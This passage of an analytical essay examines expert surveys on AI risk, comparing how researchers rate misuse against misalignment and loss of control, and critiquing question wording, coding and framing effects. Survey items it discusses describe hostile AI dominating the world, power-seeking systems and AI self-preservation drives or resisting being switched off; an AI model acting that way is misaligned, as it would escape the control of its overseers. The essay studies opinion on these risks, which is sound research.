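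The probabilities are also hard to reconcile with the concern ratings. In 2023, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or lasting disempowerment through inability to control AI, yet at least one of the two misalignment scenarios substantially concerned no more than half of respondents. One might expect nearly everyone who sees a one-in-ten chance of such an outcome to be at least substantially concerned about both scenarios. The thirty-year limit on the concern ratings may explain part of the mismatch, since the question about control has no deadline. Some respondents may also have typed "10%" without thinking through what it implied.

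AI Impacts repeated the extinction questions in December 2024, and Portfolio reports the results. The median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 1,489 people gave a mean answer of 18.2%, with 51% answering at least 10% and 26% at least 25%. SMARTmania gives the same mean and median, rounded. The three 2023 versions combined had a mean of 16.6%, with 47% answering at least 10%. The doubled median therefore reflects another modest rise in the share of respondents answering at least 10%. The combined figures don't show whether the question about control still drew the highest answers.

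### How example odds can change the answers

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. The effects in the extinction questions are small next to one that Karger and colleagues found in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), which AI Impacts discusses in its FAQ. They asked college graduates for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Some first saw the odds of unlikely events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of graduates who were asked in a different way.

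If something similar applied to AI researchers, a typical answer of 5%, or 1 in 20, could have been roughly 1 in 20 million. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the examples and how much from the format. Very small chances are easy to write as "1 in X", while a box for a percentage may lead people to think of whole numbers from 0 to 100.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant a tiny chance. A person who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would presumably enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave answers well above 5%, and it would be odd if those were all meant as tiny probabilities. The FAQ adds that the effect has been seen only once, as far as its author knows, and that answers given after reading about lightning aren't necessarily more reliable.

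This is a good reply to the idea that people were rounding up. It is a weaker reply to the possibility that many had no settled figure in mind and picked a number that sounded suitably small. They might naturally enter 5% in a box for percentages, or one in a million after reading about lightning, without firmly believing either.

If unfamiliarity with small probabilities inflated the answers, people who had thought more about the subject should give lower ones. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answer to the extinction questions was instead 9% among those who had given the issue a lot or a great deal of thought, and 5% among those who had given it little or very little. But as Grace and colleagues point out about a similar result, some people may have thought about the subject because they were already worried. Thinking about AI risk also doesn't necessarily involve comparing it with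 small risks such as lightning strikes. The obvious test would be to show example odds to a random half of the researchers.

Example odds could change the size of an endorsement gap without changing the ratio between the two estimates. Suppose a group put the chance of catastrophe at 10% for misuse and 5% for misalignment, a gap of five percentage points. If example odds made both estimates a million times smaller, the gap would shrink to five millionths of a point, but the group would still consider misuse twice as likely as misalignment. It would therefore make sense to report the ratio as well as the difference. Concern ratings avoid this problem because respondents don't have to enter a number.

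Differences between surveys are harder to trace to wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put an adapted version of the general extinction question to the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a mean of 16.2% in the AI Impacts survey. The audience chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and their question had an added parenthesis about AI development continuing "unimpeded". They had also chosen to attend an event about existential risk, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did. Any of these differences could have raised the answers, so the full 34-point difference should not be attributed to wording.

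### Do extinction questions invite alarm?

Some AI researchers object to asking about extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticisms that followed the 2023 results. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objected that some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that can outperform humans at every task. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

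Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen, what the AI systems could do or when they would exist. He thought this vagueness draws attention away from more urgent problems that AI is already causing. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts gets some of its funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

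Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told the magazine that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In the FAQ, which AI Impacts published in October 2025, she says the team had people talk through draft questions aloud to learn how they understood them. She also says funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any particular donor. The funders' motives matter less here than the wording, because AI Impacts has published the questions and anyone can judge whether they are leading.

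Van Erven is right that the general question doesn't specify a mechanism, but that doesn't seem to explain the high numbers, since answers were higher when the question was specifically about inability to control AI. He could fairly reply that "inability to control" is still vague and possibly more suggestive.

Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to a different question. AI Impacts asked 2,704 people to assume that there will be machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9% and the median 5%. The three extinction questions don't include that assumption, and their means were higher, at 14% to 19%, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the assumption were inflating the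 answers.

The comparison does support the more general charge that asking about extinction raises the numbers. Nearly everyone who took the survey answered both kinds of question. One asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, with extinction as an example of the "extremely bad" one, and the mean for that outcome was 9%. The other asked only about extinction or severe disempowerment, and the mean for its general version was 16.2%. In the first case 38% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 47% in the second. The outcomes aren't identical, since someone might regard disempowerment as bad but not extremely bad, but asking about the outcome separately probably accounts for part of the increase. The median was 5% both times, so the difference in means comes mostly from people who gave higher answers.

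The order of the questions limits how far this criticism applies to the endorsement gap. According to the FAQ, half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example. These appear to be the 1,345 people who rated the eleven scenarios. If so, the disputed questions came too late to influence the ratings that put misuse ahead of misalignment. But rating the scenarios may have influenced the later answers about extinction. The published data would allow a comparison of those answers between people who had rated the scenarios and people who hadn't.

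Another weakness, which Grace names in the FAQ, is that nobody knows which outcomes respondents had in mind. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover any event that would effectively end humanity's prospects, even if some people survived. Some respondents wrote comments about risks other than extinction, and Grace suspects that "extinction" and "permanent and severe human disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind. Someone thinking of disempowerment might picture a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow, so the answers to the general question may reflect misuse more than headlines about AI wiping out humanity suggest.

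## What do researchers say when they name their own worries?

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers what worried them and let them answer in their own words. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, which they describe as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. About three times as many concerned malicious use.

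The paper presents the 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term risks. Yet in the AI Impacts ratings, at least a third of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about each misalignment scenario. Both results can be right, because one survey asked researchers to name their own worries and the other asked them to rate given scenarios.

### How the team collected and sorted the answers

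The UCL team started from 43,325 preprints (papers shared online, usually before peer review) posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four areas: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. The preprints had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed a random 99,516 of them. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The response rate was 7.6%, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

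This group is broader than the conference authors AI Impacts contacted. It includes scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI, although 95% of respondents said their job involved AI "mostly" or "somewhat". About 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", received 3,718 written answers. To count them, the team sorted them into categories, or codes, by hand after finding topic-modelling software unhelpful. One researcher first sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 codes, which the team then discussed and refined to 51. These included one for answers that didn't address the question and one for answers that fitted nowhere else. An answer that raised several worries could receive up to three codes.

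Karanam was the primary coder for *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* She acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories, but thinks people who know the debates about AI can notice distinctions that software would miss. The paper reports no check of how often a second person working independently would choose the same codes. This matters most for codes with similar meanings, several of which concern misuse and misalignment.

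### What worried them most

The table shows every code for which the paper gives a share, grouped by subject instead of in the paper's rough order of frequency.

| Subject | Codes, with the share of answers that received each | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful use and deception | malicious use 10.6%, misuse 9.9%, misinformation 8.8%, manipulation 1.9%, fraud 0.9% | 32.1% |
| Control and advanced AI | alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4%, advanced AI 2.0%, human in the loop 1.9%, safety 1.6%, disempowerment 1.0% | 13.9% |
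| Faults and side effects of AI systems | bias 4.5%, privacy 4.0%, performance 4.0%, black box 3.8%, energy and resource 1.4%, environment 1.3%, security 1.2%, slop 1.1%, training data 1.1%, specific applications 0.7%, indistinguishability 0.7%, transparency 0.6%, data contamination 0.3% | 24.7% |
| Overreliance | overuse 3.3%, uncritical use 3.0%, deskilling 2.3%, anthropomorphisation 0.5% | 9.1% |
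| Work and society | impact on jobs 7.1%, general societal impacts 5.2%, inequality 3.8%, creativity 1.0%, geopolitics 0.2% | 17.3% |
| Companies and governance | regulation 4.0%, power concentration 3.9%, profit-driven 3.2%, irresponsibility 3.0%, tech companies 2.1%, speed 1.6%, costs 0.6%, participation 0.1% | 18.5% |
| Hype, understanding and the research field | public understanding of AI 5.4%, hype 5.1%, expert understanding 1.6%, slowing progress 1.0%, AI research ecosystem 0.9% | 14.0% |
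| Unspecific or no worry | ethics 2.4%, general concerns 1.7%, not applicable 1.5%, nothing 1.4% | 7.0% |

No single worry dominates. Even malicious use, the most common, is missing from 89% of the answers.

The three most common codes are malicious use, misuse and misinformation, which add up to 29%. The two that correspond most closely to misalignment and loss of control, "alignment and control" and "existential risk", add up to 7%. Misuse's lead of about 22 points is a difference in salience (how readily a concern comes to mind without a list), not in endorsement.

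Adding the shares for different codes can count the same person twice. The shares in the table sum to about 137%, so the average answer received 1.4 codes, and at least 18% of answers must have received more than one. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers received at least one of the codes "malicious use", "misuse", "overuse" and "uncritical use". The shares for those four codes add up to 26.8%, so they overlap by only about two points.

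The paper gives no such figure for the other combinations. If everyone who wrote about misinformation also received the code for misuse or malicious use, the 29% would shrink to roughly 18–20%. The 7% would shrink to 4% if every answer about existential risk also counted as one about alignment and control. Depending on these overlaps, misuse leads by 11 to 25 points.

The meaning of the codes matters more. The paper describes "misuse" as "incorrect or inappropriate use of AI", which would include a doctor who means no harm but relies on a chatbot for a diagnosis it can't make. The paper's sample answer, about a powerful tool in the wrong hands, does suggest a wrongdoer. But Karanam writes that few respondents described a specific case, so it is often unclear whether they had deliberate or accidental harm in mind. "Misinformation" is also ambiguous, like the AI Impacts scenario about false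 information.

The misalignment codes are uncertain too. "Existential risk" doesn't specify a cause, so it could include some worries about misuse. Other codes include some worries about losing control. The sample answer for "disempowerment" is about humans losing power as AI systems become more capable and general. The one for "human in the loop" is about people handing important decisions to algorithms, which resembles the "passive" loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*. "Safety" and "advanced AI" may include similar answers. Adding these four codes raises the misalignment total from 7.4% to 13.9%.

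The next table shows how far misuse leads under different choices, by simple addition and without correcting for overlaps.

| Codes counted as misuse | Lead over "alignment and control" and "existential risk" (points) | Lead if the four related codes also count (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use, misuse, misinformation | 21.9 | 15.4 |
| Malicious use, misinformation | 12.0 | 5.5 |
| Malicious use only | 3.2 | −3.3 |

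The bottom right figure uses uneven criteria, strict for misuse and generous for misalignment. The top left figure is more natural, but using it means assuming that everyone with the "misuse" code was referring to deliberate harm. Leaving that code out nearly halves misuse's lead.

Present harms have at most a small lead over misalignment. Bias, privacy and performance (which covers false output) add up to 12.5%, five points more than the two main misalignment codes. Individually, at 4.5%, 4.0% and 4.0%, they are almost level with "alignment and control" at 4.0%. This fits the AI Impacts results, in which bias ranked just above the scenario about wrongly set goals.

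### What the same researchers chose from a list

The UCL team also asked respondents in which ways, if any, AI could have a negative impact on people's lives, and let them choose several answers from a list of possible harms. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) gives the percentages for the four most popular choices, shown here beside the closest codes from the open question.

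| Harm on the list | Share who ticked it | Closest codes in the written answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation and fake news | 77% | misinformation 8.8% |
| Use of personal data without consent | 65% | privacy 4.0%, training data 1.1% |
| More cybercrime | 59% | security 1.2%, fraud 0.9% |
| Less social interaction | 47% | general societal impacts 5.2% |

Nearly nine times as many people ticked misinformation as wrote about it. The gap is even larger for cybercrime, though some answers about criminals were probably coded as "malicious use" instead. Some gap was inevitable because people could tick more than one harm. The bar for ticking a harm was also low, since it only had to be something AI *could* cause.

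The team took the list from an Office for National Statistics survey that asked the British public about effects on their own lives (ONS, 2023). The public most often chose the same three harms as the researchers: use of personal data without consent (72%), difficulty telling whether news is fake (68%) and cybercrime (60%). O'Donovan and colleagues see this as surprising agreement about risk, but two groups with very different knowledge might also tick the same familiar items on a list. The public's answers have since shifted to 81% for fake news and 77% for personal data (ONS, 2026), so the researchers' figures may also be out of date.

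The interpretation of these results depends on whether the list included an option about loss of control. The text of the UCL paper and the ONS reports mentions no such option, only the four above, worse customer service, threats to jobs, lower income and no negative impact. But the full list appears only in charts and data files, so the text doesn't settle the question. If the option was missing, the researchers couldn't choose it, and its absence from the top results is no evidence of how many were worried about loss of control. If it was included, at most 47% chose it, because reduced social interaction came fourth with 47%, but that could still be a large share of the researchers.

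### How far open and closed questions can diverge

The two UCL questions differ in several ways besides the list, but survey researchers have tested the effect of a list directly. In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott describe an experiment in which they asked some Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Others got the same question with four problems to choose from: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. Schuman and Scott picked these because people rarely raised them unprompted. They also told the second group that they could name a different problem.

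Only about 2% of the first group named any of the four problems, compared with 60% of the second. Respondents in both groups could give only one answer, so the number of answers allowed can't explain the difference. The list brought the four problems to mind and probably also signalled what kind of answer the interviewer expected. All other problems combined fell from about 98% of answers to 40%, even though respondents could still name one.

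The 2% understates how many people cared about schools, because many would have agreed that schools mattered if someone had mentioned them. Most of the 60% who chose one of the four problems would have named a different one without prompting, so that figure overstates how many thought one of the four was the most important. Many people can endorse a concern that few raise unprompted, so we can't infer from the 3% for existential risk how many researchers would endorse that concern if asked about it.

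### Does the 3% correct the focus on existential risk?

A researcher who considers ten dangers extreme can name only one as the greatest worry, so the results don't record the other nine. For example, 8.8% named misinformation, while 77% ticked it. The 3.4% for existential risk doesn't show that researchers dismiss that risk, just as the 8.8% doesn't show that they consider misinformation overblown.

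O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers and researchers to work on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. But if a low share of first mentions counted against a concern, it would also count against bias (4.5%), privacy (4.0%) and environmental damage (1.3%).

The 3% figure also depends on how the team separated its codes. If a single code had covered alignment, control and existential risk, its share would have been between 4.0% and 7.4%. At the top of that range, these risks together would have been the fourth most common worry, just ahead of jobs. Karanam says the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group was worried about the control or alignment of future AI.

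Asking for a single worry can also magnify a small difference. Someone who finds misuse slightly more worrying than misalignment counts the same as someone who thinks misalignment is nonsense. This may be why the ratio of misuse to misalignment concern is so much higher in the written answers than in the AI Impacts ratings. In the ratings, average endorsement of the misuse scenarios was between 1.3 and 2.4 times that of the misalignment scenarios. Among the written answers, the three misuse codes together were four times as common as the two misalignment codes. The surveys reached different people and the categories don't match exactly, but we would expect asking for a single worry to produce a higher ratio.

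The open question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone who finds the hype tiresome counts as much as someone who expects a catastrophe. In only 1.4% of the answers, respondents said that nothing about AI worried them, although 54% of the survey's respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks.

The paper also concludes that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. The phrase comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. But 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most tasks, though the survey gave no definition or date, so some who agreed may have been thinking of the distant future. Still,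 people who think AGI is inevitable don't obviously see AI as normal technology.

The written answers suggest that AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. When asked for their greatest worry, at most 14% gave an answer that fell under any of the six "Control and advanced AI" codes, and that total assumes the codes never overlap. Believing in AGI made only a modest difference. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% raised existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed, though these figures probably describe each code separately because they are too low to cover both together. Karanam adds that the share for existential risk was much the same in universities and industry.

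The survey is good evidence that extinction is not researchers' main fear, but a large minority could still take the risk seriously. The same people could easily have produced both this result and the AI Impacts median estimate of a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment through loss of control.

Different views on AGI might also help explain why opinion on misalignment is divided. Among people who doubted that AGI is inevitable, 10% named hype as a worry, compared with 2% of those who expected it. Someone who thinks the technology is oversold has little reason to fear that it will escape human control. Concern about misuse doesn't depend on views about AGI, because a scammer can do plenty of harm with today's systems.

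### The case for leaving the box blank

Open questions are useful because they don't suggest the answer. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to put a probability on human extinction, which they think leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risks. The researchers quoted by Scientific American had a similar objection. UCL's open question didn't suggest rogue AI, so the 3.4% who wrote about existential risk brought it up themselves.

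But lists can inflate misuse concerns in the same way. Some of the 86% who gave false information a high rating in the AI Impacts survey might never have mentioned it without a prompt. An open question doesn't prompt for either misuse or misalignment, and on the most natural reading of the codes, respondents mentioned misuse more often. That makes it harder to dismiss the gap as a product of how AI Impacts worded its scenarios.

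Open questions also reveal worries that survey designers overlook. Public misunderstanding of AI, hype, privacy and "black box" systems whose reasoning nobody can follow each appeared in about 4–5% of the UCL answers, but none is among the eleven AI Impacts scenarios. Few respondents to the AI Impacts survey added a concern of their own, though they had the option. Perhaps the rest were satisfied with the list, but Schuman and Scott's respondents also tended to choose from the listed options when they could have named something else.

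People writing in their own words can also say what doesn't worry them. One respondent wrote of fearing bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations, and specifically not a superintelligent AI that goes rogue. That answer is direct evidence that the respondent compared misuse with misalignment and worried more about misuse. Most of the sample answers in the paper don't make this comparison.

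Even with an open question, what comes to mind first depends on the news, a person's own work and the questions they have just answered. O'Donovan and colleagues number the open question 2.2 but don't say whether the list of harms came before or after it. If the list came first, respondents had just read about fake news and cybercrime, which may have prompted some of the answers about misinformation.

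A survey could measure salience and endorsement in the same group by asking people to name their greatest worry and then to rate a list that includes both misuse and misalignment. The UCL survey came close to this for misinformation, which 8.8% named and 77% ticked, but the published text has no second figure of that kind for misalignment.

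## Do other expert surveys show the same gap?

Two older surveys each asked their respondents about both misuse and misalignment. In 2019, machine-learning researchers rated misuse slightly above misalignment, by a margin that could be due to chance. In 2020, researchers who worked on AI safety and governance thought misalignment was more likely than misuse to cause an AI catastrophe. Both surveys took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they may not reflect what experts think now. Most later surveys cover only one kind of concern.

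### Thirteen problems to manage, 2019

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues ran a survey in September and October 2019. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the conferences AI Impacts later used, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

One question covered thirteen issues that AI raises. Respondents used a slider from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important") to rate how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage each issue carefully over the next ten years. Each person saw five issues picked at random, so between 147 and 179 people rated each one.

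| Issue to manage | Class | Mean (0–3) | Difference from alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness and transparency of AI in criminal justice | Present harm | 2.59 | +0.24 |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | Unreliable systems | 2.58 | +0.23 |
| Critical system failures, e.g. a regional power outage or a market crash | Unreliable systems | 2.57 | +0.22 |
| Data privacy | Present harm | 2.55 | +0.20 |
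| AI-assisted surveillance that violates civil liberties | Misuse | 2.53 | +0.18 |
| Fake and harmful content online | Misuse | 2.47 | +0.12 |
| Misuse of lethal autonomous weapons | Misuse | 2.47 | +0.12 |
| Accuracy and transparency of AI in medical diagnosis | Unreliable systems | 2.45 | +0.10 |
| AI cyberattacks | Misuse | 2.40 | +0.05 |
| AI systems that are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" | Misalignment | 2.35 | 0 |
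| Living standards of people who lose their jobs to automation | Economic or social change | 2.27 | −0.08 |
| Fairness and transparency of AI in hiring | Present harm | 2.18 | −0.17 |
| US–China competition over AI | Other | 1.77 | −0.58 |

Zhang and colleagues don't group the issues, so the table's grouping is open to argument. In that grouping, the four misuse issues average 2.47, which is 0.12 above alignment, or 4% of the scale's range. If we treat the ratings as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about zero to 0.25. Surveillance is the only misuse issue whose individual lead over alignment would be hard to attribute to chance.

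The result also depends on what counts as misalignment. The survey's examples of critical failures include a trillion-dollar market crash caused by automated algorithms. A trading program that crashes the market while seeking profit is pursuing its goal in a way nobody wanted, so critical failures could reasonably count as misalignment too. The misalignment average would then be 2.46, and misuse would lead by only 0.01.

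These researchers did not consistently rate present harms higher either. They rated bias in criminal justice highest, but bias in hiring second from bottom, below alignment. Those two ratings differ by 0.41, more than three times misuse's lead over alignment, so the setting of the bias mattered more to them than the difference between misuse and misalignment.

The alignment item was easy to endorse, because a researcher who thinks rogue AI is a fantasy could still consider it very important that AI systems are safe and trustworthy. But the item names no particular harm, and a power outage is easier to picture. The question was also about what governments and companies should manage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain the low score for US–China competition, since researchers may have thought the risks were real but doubted that careful management would help. Some may likewise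 have seen alignment as a problem for scientists.

The paper gives average ratings but not the percentage of respondents who chose each rating, so readers can't calculate an endorsement gap from these figures. An average of 2.35 is compatible with anything from about 35% to 100% of respondents rating alignment at least "somewhat important". The averages also leave little room for a gap, because nearly every issue scores between 2.2 and 2.6 on a scale that stops at 3.

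Multiplying each published standard error by the square root of the number of respondents gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation. It is about 0.75 for alignment and autonomous weapons, and about 0.65 for fake content, cyberattacks and surveillance. Researchers were therefore about as divided over alignment as over autonomous weapons, and slightly more divided over alignment than over the other three misuse issues. The standard errors are rounded to two decimal places, so these small differences are uncertain.

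Members of the American public had rated the same issues in 2018, and their ratings showed almost no gap. They gave alignment 2.55 and the four misuse issues an average of 2.57. The researchers rated misuse slightly lower than the public did and alignment much lower.

Other answers in the survey suggest that these researchers cared about both subjects. 68% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. The survey described this research as work on making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at behaving as their operators intend, so it is mostly about misalignment and reliability. A smaller majority, 59%, agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethics of publishing work that might be harmful before they publish it. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers want to address the misuse of their work. The nine-point difference doesn't show a gap in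 favour of misalignment, because supporting research on a problem is a much smaller commitment for a researcher than agreeing to have their own papers reviewed.

Rating a kind of misuse as important also didn't always mean strongly opposing work on the tools for it. Surveillance scored highest of the four misuse issues, but only 20% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers developing surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, compared with 58% for lethal autonomous weapons. A survey that measured concern about misuse by opposition to building the tools would have ranked weapons above surveillance.

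### What would cause a catastrophe, 2020

In August 2020, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. They then divided the probability among possible causes, including misuse and misalignment. The survey was sent to 135 people at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied.

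Respondents could choose from five scenarios and "other". Three of the scenarios involve misalignment:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Several AI systems, trained by accident to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people really want, and humanity gradually loses influence over its future.

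Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, illustrates the third with a robot policeman. Its makers tell it to reduce the crime rate, so it makes crimes harder to report.

The fourth scenario is that AI worsens a war between humans, and the fifth is that people deliberately misuse AI outside such a war. In the war scenario, deliberate human action causes the catastrophe, possibly with AI-enabled weapons. Much of that scenario would therefore be misuse as defined in the first section.

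There was almost no gap between misuse and misalignment when the five scenarios were compared individually. The median answer for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and the mean was between 15% and 18%. "Other" had a median of 20% and a mean of 25%.

These experts considered misalignment a more likely cause of an AI catastrophe than misuse, whether or not war counts as misuse. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined probability of 50%. The mean probability was 15–18% for misuse alone and 30–36% for misuse and war together.

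However, the form of the question may have raised the total for misalignment. Three of the six boxes were for misalignment, and people who are unsure how to divide 100% tend to put something in every box. An even split would have put 16.7% in each, close to the means that Clarke and colleagues found. If the survey had offered one box for misalignment and three for misuse (say terrorists, dictators and criminals), the totals might have been very different.

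The near-equal averages came from conflicting answers, not consensus. Of the 75 respondents, 96% gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. Yet every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. But when Clarke and colleagues asked respondents how certain they were of their answers, the median reply was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The spread of answers bears on the claim that experts agree about misuse but are split on loss of control. For the single hostile system, the best-known loss-of-control scenario, the middle half of answers ran from 5% to 20%. The range was at least as wide for every other option, including misuse, so by this measure specialists disagreed about misuse at least as much as they did about the single hostile system.

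The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten was surprised that misuse and war didn't come out well ahead. He argued that even if the speculation about superintelligence is right, people could use AI to destroy themselves before anyone builds it. One answer is that a disaster must be extremely severe to count as an existential catastrophe. An attack with an engineered virus could kill millions of people without permanently ruining humanity's prospects, so a respondent who expected many such attacks could still have given misuse a low probability in this survey.

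That would fit the pattern in the AI Impacts ratings, where misuse's lead shrinks when the misuse scenario is about as severe as the misalignment one. In Clarke and colleagues' survey, which fixes severity at the highest possible level, misuse has no lead. But its respondents were also a very different group, most of whom had chosen to work on the risks of advanced AI, so the difference can't be attributed to severity alone.

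The experts also gave these probabilities on the assumption that a catastrophe had happened. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is almost certain and someone who thinks it is nearly impossible could both give misuse 20%. The answers show which causes these experts found more plausible than others, but not how many of them were worried about any of the causes.

In a discussion of the results, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett accepted several criticisms. Their definition covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this might include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI system would have prevented if anyone had built one. The researchers replied that they meant to include such cases but should have told respondents so. They also acknowledged that the scenarios overlap, and advised readers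 to take the results "with a grain of salt".

By the time of the survey, 69% of respondents had lowered the probability they gave to the single hostile system scenario when they began working on the subject. Six years and several generations of AI systems have passed since then, so there is little reason to assume they would give the same answers now.

### Surveys about catastrophe, without misuse

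*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022. The analysis covers 327 researchers who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

One statement in the survey was that the decisions of AI systems could plausibly lead, before 2100, to a disaster at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Counting weak answers, 36% of those who took a side agreed and 64% disagreed, so NLP researchers were split on this question.

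It is harder to say what they were split about. Someone who thought the chance was 1% could have agreed that it was "plausible". The comparison to "all-out nuclear war" was also extreme, and some respondents commented that they would have accepted a milder version. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% understates how many were seriously concerned about the negative effects of AI.

Other respondents objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all, because people choose their training data and design and decide how to use them. This objection resembles the dispute over where misuse ends and misalignment begins. If a general lets an AI system decide when to launch missiles and the system starts a war by mistake, the system made the decision, but a human gave it that power. Agreement with the statement is therefore evidence of concern about both misalignment and reckless use.

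The survey's closest question to one about misuse was whether it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. That question is about researchers' duties. A researcher might be very worried about misuse and still think it right to release such a system, for example so that others can study its weaknesses. The difference between the answers to this question and those on misalignment would therefore not measure an endorsement gap.

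Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how their peers would answer. Respondents knew that artificial general intelligence was a controversial subject in their field, but on average they expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, and only 17% did. Since researchers can be wrong by 30 points about opinion in their own field, an expert's impression that colleagues are divided over misalignment can't replace a survey.

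Severin Field's survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* has a much higher headline figure. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 (10%) took part. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The next table shows the six statements most relevant to catastrophe and control.

| Statement (some shortened) | Agree | Standard deviation (scale 1–5) |
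| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 1.13 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 1.03 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.19 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.31 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 1.07 |
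| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.32 |

The 77% (78% in the paper's abstract) isn't a measure of concern about misalignment, since a researcher could agree with the statement because of engineered viruses. The statement is also mild, because it is only about what researchers *should* be concerned about. At least 20% of respondents must have agreed both with it and with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, because the two shares add up to 120%. A respondent can consistently think that a risk deserves professional attention and that other people exaggerate it.

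The statements about drives and off switches are closer to misalignment and loss of control, and they got much less agreement. About half the respondents expected advanced AI systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and control. About a third thought people could always turn off a badly behaved system. Answers about the off switch varied the most among the nine statements, with a standard deviation of 1.32. An even split across the five options would have given 1.41.

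Field concludes that experts fall into two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. His evidence is that certain answers were correlated. For instance, people who thought AI systems would be tools without goals also tended to think that we could turn them off. These correlations show that the beliefs are connected, but they don't establish that there are two groups, because similar correlations would appear if opinions were spread continuously between the two views, with most people somewhere in the middle.

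None of the nine statements is about misuse. Misuse does come up in another part of the survey, where participants read one of four passages before rating the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings about advanced technology. The fourth was a magazine article about a way to block the malicious use of AI. Field chose it as a neutral baseline because it didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Unfortunately, he didn't ask participants about the danger it described.

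### Surveys about AI in general

In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed the US public and 1,013 AI experts to compare their opinions (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). The experts were optimistic on the whole, with 76% saying AI would benefit them personally and 15% saying it would harm them.

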